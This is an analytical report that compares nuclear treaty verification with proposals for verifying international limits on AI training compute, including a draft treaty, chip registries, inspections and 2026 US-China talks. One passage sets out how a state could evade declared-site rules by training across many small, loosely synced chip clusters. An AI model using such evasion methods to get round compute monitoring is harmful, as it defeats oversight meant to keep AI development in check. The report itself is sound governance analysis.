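The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had three years to destroy them, and until then had to keep them at listed sites. After that, any such missile violated the treaty, wherever it was. The main remaining worry was that a factory would make more.

Each side could therefore post inspectors outside one of the other's missile assembly plants for up to 13 years. The Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets one at Magna, Utah. A fence surrounded each plant, and any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through a single gate. Inspectors could measure these vehicles and use sensors to image their contents. They could also have a vehicle opened without warning eight times a year.

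The chance of catching a violation depended on how many banned missiles a country shipped. Suppose a plant sent out 50 large vehicles a year and the inspectors relied only on the eight openings, chosen at random. If ten vehicles carried banned missiles, the inspectors would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one. If only one did, the chance would be 16%. The low chance of catching a single missile was acceptable because a country needs a fair number of them to gain a military advantage, but a single training run can break a cap.

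The START treaty kept the monitors at the gate but used them to count permitted missiles as they left the factory. New START dropped the monitors and instead required each side to give at least 48 hours' notice before solid-fuel missiles left a factory. By then Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year, and one American inspector described the work at Votkinsk as "very monotonous". Gate monitoring had never covered secret production elsewhere, so it always depended on intelligence about other plants.

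### Atomic safeguards and undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and accept the agency's safeguards. The standard safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, concentrated routine inspections on agreed points within declared facilities. It also required each state to set up its own system of accounting for the material, so national oversight and international verification developed together.

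Iraq satisfied routine inspections while running a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha and could account for the declared material there. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council uncovered the programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings outside the routine inspections, and some at sites Iraq had never declared.

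The agency already had a right on paper to request "special inspections" of other locations. When it requested one in North Korea in February 1993, the government refused and the next month announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to declare far more, including factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can seek access elsewhere to resolve doubts about a declaration. They can also take swabs to detect work with uranium, which leaves traces that are hard to remove.

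The protocol is voluntary, and inspectors can lose the access it gives them. Iran, for example, applied it provisionally from 2016 until February 2021. But the protocol corrected the older system's worst weakness, which was that a state could largely decide where inspectors looked by choosing what to declare.

### When inspectors could not get in

The INF and New START inspections were exceptions in a long history of refusal and interruption:

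| Date | Change in access | What the other side still had |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | No treaty inspections on Soviet territory | Satellites and other intelligence |
| 2001 | INF inspections end, as the treaty provided | Satellites and a permanent ban |
| 2020 | New START visits stop during the pandemic | Satellites, data exchanges and notices |
| February 2023 | Russia suspends New START | Satellites and a Russian promise to keep the limits |
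| 5 February 2026 | New START expires | Satellites |

For decades Soviet governments treated foreign inspection as a cover for spying. Disagreement over the number of inspections was one reason the test ban of the early 1960s left underground nuclear tests legal. The agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites, which each side promised not to obstruct. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) notes that the US Senate never ratified one of them, SALT II, but that both countries observed it until 1986. Satellites could verify limits on objects as large as missile silos. Similarly, two states could probably verify limits on the construction of giant data centres without inspectors, but not limits on what the chips inside them do.

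The INF Treaty ended in a dispute that satellites could not settle. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating it with a ground-launched cruise missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*. Russia maintained that the missile, the 9M729, complied with the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2019. A cruise missile's range depends heavily on the size of its internal fuel tank, and UNIDIR sees no obvious way to verify that size without access to the missile. The right to inspect had ended in 2001 and had only covered listed sites. The case resembles the problem with chips, because finding the missile did not show whether it was legal.

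The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in 2020. For almost three years they kept exchanging data, but neither could check how many warheads the other had put on its missiles. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet, Russia refused when the United States tried to restart inspections in 2022. Russia accused Washington of obstructing Russian inspectors' travel. The agreed pause had given Russia an easy way to keep inspectors out. An AI agreement would be less vulnerable to this if instruments at the data centres kept sending data when people couldn't travel.

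In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits but stopped carrying out the verification measures, so the American copy of the site list began to go out of date. A list of missiles goes out of date slowly because missiles stay in service for decades, but a list of data centres would do so much faster because training compute grows so quickly.

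Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States had not responded by the time New START expired to a Russian offer to keep observing its limits informally. Even while the treaty was in force, either country could have left with three months' notice. That much notice is useful when building up a force takes years, and Morić and Korda cite an estimate that the two countries might double their deployed warheads in "only a few years". A large data centre, however, could finish a frontier training run within weeks.

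Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement that would revive the data exchanges and make weapons easier to see from space. For example, each country could open its silo doors when a satellite passed over and paint codes on its mobile launchers. They concede that satellites could not distinguish a real warhead from a decoy.

### Why chips are harder to check than missiles

A missile outside the permitted sites is itself a violation, but a chip is legal almost everywhere and can switch from serving customers to training a model within a day. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful behaviour in advance. A cap on training compute avoids part of this problem because inspectors only have to measure the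 size of the training run, though they still have to know what the chips did.

Arms controllers often avoid such questions with counting rules. New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, whatever it carried. For a missile stored in pieces, the first stage counted as the whole missile, so taking it apart didn't remove it from the total. A similar rule for AI could assume that every chip at a site was training one model all year. At the efficiency used earlier, 100,000 H100s would then count as about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP, or 13 times a cap of 10²⁶. Almost every large data centre would exceed the cap even if it trained nothing, so the rule would have to depend on how the chips were used.

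Private ownership makes access harder, though not impossible. The Magna plant belonged to a private contractor, Hercules, and still had Soviet inspectors at its gate. But Hercules was building missiles for the US government, which had negotiated the inspections. A cloud company may have thousands of customers who never agreed to any inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists corporate activity and sensitive information as likely similarities between the two fields. It predicts that states will be less willing to bear the costs of verification for AI, at least while they give AI security a lower priority.

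Unlike a missile launch, a training run can also be divided among several sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) deliberately assumes that this will become possible with little loss of efficiency, which would mean that small data centres need checking too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) acknowledges that advances in distributed training would weaken the comparison with nuclear energy.

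### Which nuclear rules would work for data centres

The logic of the site list still applies if a treaty bans large undeclared clusters as well as oversized training runs, as some AI treaty proposals would. The verifier could then prove a breach by finding such a cluster, without establishing what it had trained. But finding one would be hard, because a cluster of the minimum size suggested earlier, about 3,200 H100s, wouldn't stand out on a satellite image.

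Verification would have to rely more on production records than it did for missiles. AI has an advantage over nuclear technology here, at least for now. Belfield notes that each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. An equivalent of the Votkinsk gate at a few chip factories could therefore cover most production, until China makes enough advanced chips of its own to change that.

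Serial-number checks would also work well for chips, despite the huge number of them. Suppose a site lists 700,000 chips and its operator has secretly moved 3,200 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who picked 650 serial numbers at random from the list and asked to see those chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the operator can't put a missing chip's number on another chip.

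Short-notice visits would be much less useful at data centres. Russia needed most of an hour to drive its mobile missiles away, but an operator can stop a training run in seconds and delete the logs soon afterwards. Computation also leaves no traces like the uranium inspectors can swab from a wall. The continuous monitoring at the INF factory gates is a better model for a data centre, where instruments could record power use and chip activity between visits. Harack and colleagues think verifying rules on data centre computations could become possible within a few years if states make a serious effort to build the necessary hardware.

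The nuclear treaties also offer ways to protect secrets. New START kept the exact coordinates of sites out of public releases unless both sides agreed, so a government could tell its rival where a base was without telling everyone else. Inspectors could count warheads without learning their design because the warheads were covered. Belfield describes a comparable technique for chips, in which an auditor sends a random chip a mathematical challenge. If the answer comes late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the work. The chip could also be serving customers, so a late answer would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a breach.

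Access to unlisted sites would be at least as important for AI as it became for the IAEA, and probably harder to negotiate. Neither the INF Treaty nor New START allowed inspectors to go wherever they had suspicions. The 1991 START treaty allowed visits to "suspect sites", but only to a few selected in advance. Woolf considered a wider right too intrusive for nuclear missiles, because it could have given inspectors access to unrelated military facilities. States might accept such access more readily for commercial data centres, but they would be most likely to refuse it for military and intelligence sites, where a government could most easily hide a training run.

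## AI treaty proposals that confine training to declared sites

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would have states list the sites that hold AI chips, roughly as New START had them list sites for missiles. The four lead researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want states to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely, which could take decades. They concede that governments aren't ready to sign such a treaty and describe its numbers as best guesses. The draft is still worth studying for anyone who wants a milder agreement, because it specifies how many chips make a site, who may enter it and who may switch it off.

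### Thresholds, sites and inspectors

The draft of November 2025 limits both the size of training runs and the number of chips that anyone may keep outside monitored sites:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training within those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve it first |
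| Training | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at a declared site |

These limits are very strict. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computing as the draft would allow, and the EU AI Act's threshold for extra duties is ten times the draft's limit. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of them, and nobody can recall those copies, so the draft limits how much further anyone may train them.

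The 16-chip limit follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, these chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

Each state would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared sites and register every chip there, with its type, location and, where possible, serial number. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors confirmed their destruction. Inspectors should be able to reach each site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, and a state with too many sites to monitor would have to merge some.

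All these sites would be on the parties' own territory. The draft doesn't require states to bring chips home or send them to a neutral country. An American company could keep chips in Malaysia if Malaysia joined, and sales between members would normally go ahead. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger building and use them remotely. A state that stayed out couldn't import chips, but its companies could still rent monitored ones in a member state. The draft therefore has a declared-site rule but no retention rule, and it would even encourage outsiders to train abroad.

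If Alder, a company from state A, trained a model in state B, both governments would be responsible for the run, because the draft covers activity on a state's territory and companies within its jurisdiction. State C's access to information about the run would depend on which state it was. The United States and China would receive everything that the treaty's technical body collected. Inspectors from both countries, present at the site, would have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP, even one in France. No other member would have these rights.

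### The power to switch chips off

The technical body could order a data centre to shut down its AI chips whenever it could not reliably check what they were doing. Inspectors would then confirm that the chips stayed off. The draft also allows for a remote switch that would let the treaty's Executive Council disable chips without entering the building.

The council's first members would be the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Either country could therefore block an order to shut down a data centre on its own territory. It could also block inspections there of suspected undeclared sites, because the host must open a site within 24 hours only once the council has approved the visit by consensus. These powers would work well against third countries but poorly against the United States and China, which have the most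 compute.

In a deadlock, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the chips. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in a few places are easier to disable. But rivals could also use the list of sites to choose targets, which gives a government that fears them a reason to leave some sites off.

Concentrating chips also shortens the time a state needs to break the treaty. At the efficiency used throughout these examples, a site with 290,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under two and a half hours. Inspectors who arrived the next day would be too late, so the draft depends on continuous monitoring. A state leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and give up its large clusters first, but a state prepared to break the cap might ignore that duty too.

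Scher and colleagues mention other ways to discourage a state from leaving the treaty. The two powers could install switches in each other's data centres, or move important AI infrastructure to third countries that could seize or destroy it. The second option would give the host countries enormous leverage. The United States seems unlikely to agree to it, since its 2025 rule would have kept at least half of American companies' compute at home.

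### Which checks need permission

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides the verifier's work into confirming that declared work was what the developer said it was and confirming that nobody is using chips for undeclared work. The paper groups verification methods by technology, but for localization it matters more whose permission each method needs. That depends mostly on where the equipment, records or people are.

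Inspectors can use satellites and outside power data without anyone's permission, and thermal images can roughly indicate a site's electricity use. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

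*Supply records* would cover several years of sales by chip designers, server makers and distributors, and a verifier would compare them with the declared sites. The verifier would need permission from the seller or its government, which often isn't the government hosting the sites. The records exist today, but smuggling leaves large gaps in them. They are useful even against secret government projects, most of which Scher and colleagues expect to have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

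Inspections need the host state's permission and the company's cooperation, which the state can usually compel by law. Inspectors count chips, read serial numbers and check how the machines are connected. States could start inspections quickly because they need no new technology. Private companies in some other industries already have permanent inspectors on site. The American nuclear regulator, for example, keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant.

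Installing *cameras* requires the same permission. They show whether anyone has opened a server or removed chips, but nothing about the computation. The technology is mature, since the IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals.

*Network measurement* relies on the fact that chips exchange much more data when they train a model than when they run one. The simplest version connects the chips with slow cables, so they can serve customers but can't train efficiently. In a more ambitious version, devices on the cables copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work. Both versions require access to the site. According to Baker and colleagues, proving from such traffic that a cluster did only what its operator declared is an unsolved problem.

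*On-chip mechanisms* make a chip record what it has done in a form its owner can't alter. They could eventually give the clearest view of all. The company has to keep them working, and the host could forbid them, but a chip exporter could also make them a condition of sale. This is an unusual advantage, because the exporter can bargain with a buyer before the chips reach the host's territory. However, China would have to trust that an American chip's reports were accurate and that the chip wasn't also being used to spy. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate of two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a capable state, and they knew of no significant progress by late 2025.

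*Checks of declared work* test whether the developer's account of a run can be reproduced. Suppose Alder divides its run into 10,000 stretches and saves the model after each one. A verifier repeats a random sample of them on a computer that both sides trust and checks that the results match. If a tenth of the stretches were false, 29 repeats would have a 95% chance of finding at least one and would use about 0.3% as much computing as the original run. Power meters would then show whether the declared jobs accounted for all the work the chips had done.

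The meters are the weak point. At a site that performs 10²⁷ FLOP, a 10% error in the estimate could hide 10²⁶, and even a 0.1% error could hide a whole run of 10²⁴. Power accounting may therefore help enforce a generous cap but would be hard to use for the draft's strict cap. Baker and colleagues say the method still needs research on how much power a given job should use and how to spot code written to fool the test.

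*Staff interviews* are simple and have precedents in nuclear inspections. Inspectors question engineers separately and look for contradictions. The host has to admit the inspectors and not punish the staff. Whistleblowers can contact a foreign government without the host's permission, but they may then need asylum, which the draft would require members to offer. Nobody knows how well interviews or whistleblowing would work in a country where staff were loyal or frightened.

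The table sets these methods against the two kinds of localization rule that matter most here:

| Method | Readiness | Permission needed | If a retention rule brings training home | If a treaty confines it to declared sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, outside power data | In use | None | Fewer countries to search | A large unlisted site is a breach |
| Supply records | Exist, with gaps | Seller or its government | Little change while chips are imported | Verifier can match deliveries to the list |
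| Inspections | Ready | Host and company | Only the home state can open the door | Host must admit inspectors |
| Cameras | Ready | Host and company | Only the home state can allow them | They cover a fixed set of buildings |
| Network measurement | Needs research | Host and company | All equipment is under one government | Operator must accept devices or slow cables |
| On-chip mechanisms | Two to five years | Company, usually host | Home state could order them by law | Every listed chip can carry them |
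| Checks of declared work | Needs research | Host and company | No foreign operator's logs to compare | Host must allow meters and repeats |
| Staff interviews | Ready | Host and staff | Fewer witnesses abroad | Host must let staff talk |

Without the host's permission, a verifier can do little except find chips. To learn what the chips are doing, it needs access to the site or to someone who works there. A retention rule therefore helps with finding chips, which satellites already do fairly well, but leaves one government to decide how much outsiders may see of what the chips are doing, which is harder to verify.

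Companies may agree to monitoring more readily than expected. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how exported chips were used, it might replace some blanket bans with permission for harmless uses. Chip companies would then gain sales and buyers would gain chips they can't get now, so both would have a commercial reason to accept monitoring.

### One site or ten

Suppose that a looser agreement lets Alder carry out a declared run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the size of Grok 4's, over 100 days. At the H100 speed and 40% efficiency used earlier, with 8.64×10⁶ seconds in 100 days, the number of chips is

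10²⁷ ÷ (0.4 × 9.89×10¹⁴ × 8.64×10⁶) ≈ 290,000 H100-equivalents.

At New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing, they would draw about 460 megawatts. Alder could put them all on one site or divide them equally between ten sites in three countries:

| | One site, one country | Ten sites, three countries |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at each site | 290,000 | 29,000 |
| Power at each site | 460 MW | 46 MW |
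| Computing done at each site | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Host governments that must agree | 1 | 3 |
| Random checks to clear all the chips as one group | 300 | 300 |
| Random checks to clear every site separately | 300 | 3,000 |

Satellites and intelligence services could probably find the sites in either case, since even the smaller ones hold well over 10,000 H100-equivalents. But 46-megawatt data centres are much more common than 460-megawatt ones, so analysts would have more buildings to rule out.

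If 1% of the chips in a group are missing or wrongly described, *n* random checks have a 0.99ⁿ chance of missing the problem, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 300. The size of the group hardly matters, so 300 checks are enough for a site with 29,000 chips or one with 290,000. A verifier who wants to clear each of ten sites separately needs about 3,000 checks.

The extra checks allow the verifier to detect a smaller number of missing chips. One per cent of the chips at a single small site is 290, compared with about 2,900 for all the chips together. To have the same chance of finding 290 missing chips at the one large site, the verifier would need about 3,000 checks there as well. Even at five minutes each, 3,000 checks take 250 hours, which a team of ten could finish in less than a week, so the extra counting required when a run is spread out is manageable.

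Getting consent from every host government is a bigger problem. If Alder puts four sites in one country and three in each of two others, and one government refuses entry, inspectors lose sight of 30% or 40% of the run. They might then confirm only 7×10²⁶ or 6×10²⁶ FLOP from the remaining logs, with no direct proof of the rest. If, for illustration, each government independently has a 90% chance of admitting inspectors as promised, the chance of seeing the whole run is 90% with one host country and 73% with three.

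But the chance of seeing at least some of the sites rises from 90% to 99.9%. One cooperative host could show the verifier three or four sites, and the network traffic there would reveal that they were exchanging data with others. Several hosts are safer if the verifier mainly fears that a single host will shut everyone out, but one host is better if a treaty provides reliable access and the verifier needs a complete total. In practice the three governments might well decide together, especially if they were allies, which would reduce the benefit of having several hosts.

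The access clause modelled on the USMCA would help with the split run because it covers every participating site. The parties would also need to use the same identifier for the run in all ten sets of logs. Otherwise Alder could present it as ten separate runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each below whatever cap applied to the total.

### Training on chips that nobody declared

Ten sites of 29,000 chips would still be on the list. A developer could cheat by using many groups of chips too small to need declaring, but how well that works depends heavily on the cap.

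For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, a cheater would need more than 18,000 groups of 16 H100s. Buying, housing and coordinating them without anyone noticing seems close to impossible. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period would need only 19 groups, which would cost under $10 million in total at 2025 prices. Each group could fit in an ordinary office building. A low cap on training compute keeps models weaker, but it also makes secret runs above the cap much easier.

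The draft's limit on memory is meant to prevent this. A group of sixteen H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so one group can hold a model of roughly 80 billion parameters. A larger model would have to be split across groups, which requires very fast connections. But each group could hold a full copy of a smaller model, train it on different data, and combine its results with the other groups' from time to time.

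A full copy of a model with 50 billion parameters, at 16 bits per parameter, is 100 gigabytes. If the groups each sent a copy once an hour, each would need a connection of about 0.2 gigabits a second, far below the 25 gigabits a second at which the draft treats machines as one cluster. The draft would still forbid this arrangement, because its definition also covers chips that work together on a job over any connection. But nobody could detect the violation from connection speed alone, and an inspector would have no routine reason to visit such a small site.

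Combining results only once an hour would probably reduce efficiency, but only a large loss would stop a determined cheater. If each chip did half as much useful work, the secret run would need 37 groups instead of 19. At the scale of Alder's run, a loss of a fifth would raise the number of chips from 290,000 to about 365,000, which is expensive but possible for a state. Harack and colleagues therefore seem sensible to plan for distributed training with little loss, since even a considerable loss wouldn't make it safe to rely on site lists.

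Scher and colleagues propose banning research into training methods that would work outside monitored sites. They also want states to monitor sales of loose chips and every member to be required to protect whistleblowers. They accept that the 16-chip limit would be hard to enforce and might still have to be lowered to eight.

Chips that had gone missing before the treaty began would be a more immediate problem. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. If they were all still working, a search that found 99% of them would leave 6,600, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five days. Monitoring every new chip from the factory onwards wouldn't help find them, so the draft also requires states to search for old chips.

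### Objections to counting compute

Scher and colleagues answer several objections to their plan. They chose the objections themselves, and some of their replies are much stronger than others.

Better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing. The draft uses a historical estimate that the requirement falls threefold every year. On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² a little over four years later, and its developer wouldn't have to report it. Single discoveries can speed this up, as the transformer did. That design, which is behind most modern language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

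The proposed response is to restrict research as well as training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. Restricting research might slow large companies down, but it seems less likely to work against a small group with a new idea, since millions of people know the basics of AI. A list of data centres does not help enforce limits on research, because researchers can work anywhere.

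A training cap also does not limit what existing models do. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that the models then available were not obviously capable of substantially advancing AI research by themselves. By the end of November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was warning that AI development might soon involve little or no human work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If Burnham is right, a data centre that trained nothing and kept to every limit on its cables could still do the research that the treaty forbids.

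Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking how finished models are used would be more intrusive and might become impossible. They see this as a reason to agree on a halt early, but it is also a reason to doubt that their draft, written for the models of 2025, would be enough now.

Computing power is only a rough measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose a low compute threshold that officials can change quickly. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that proving a developer obeyed a technical rule doesn't prove that the rule reduced the risk. That criticism applies to every compute cap, wherever the chips are.

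A more practical objection is that the technology is immature. Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to get around both on-chip and attached devices until the technology improves substantially. In the meantime, the draft would rely on people at the site and require any chips they couldn't check to be turned off. This is the strongest of the replies, because checking that a machine is off is far easier than checking what it computes. Turning off chips would also be extremely expensive, since the same chips run AI services that customers already use.

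Monitoring could expose business or military secrets and give officials too much power. Baker and colleagues would monitor only uses of thousands of chips over several months and require more than one party to approve enforcement. The draft would allow military sites to use more automated checks and admit fewer foreigners. Scher and colleagues also argue that an uncontrolled race would be worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of fewer than ten people. This argument will persuade only those who already think superintelligence is close.

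### Official talks in December 2026

Governments are discussing much more modest steps. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington useful information about Chinese advances and weaknesses. Verification would also give each side such information about the other, but it would require each to reveal its own.

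China's commerce ministry said the first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

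The planned agenda includes methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare ways of evaluating models before release. But ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

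Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access to AI chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls continued. The military promise would be even harder to verify than a training cap, because it concerns what commanders do with a finished model.

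Scher and colleagues suggest a series of stages that could lead to their treaty, and by that measure the talks are at an early point. The two governments have made a start with joint declarations and a secure channel, which belong to the first two stages. The second stage also includes a confidential yearly exchange of data centre locations and capacities, and advance notice of major training runs. Those would be the first steps towards a site list, but the points announced so far don't include them. A ban on large runs comes two stages later.

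Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a wider agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". Under its four principles, people could tell when AI was going wrong and intervene, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts could check how developers managed those risks, and AI would serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain is putting this effort ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

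The principle of independent checks comes closest to verification, but it applies to developers and does not restrict where they train. A government could satisfy it with domestic auditors and keep foreign inspectors out. It could also invite foreign experts, and Burnham has offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. Burnham could get a compact without them, but together they own more than four-fifths of the AI compute delivered since 2022.

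Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The Prime Minister's Office has promised that the AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before then.
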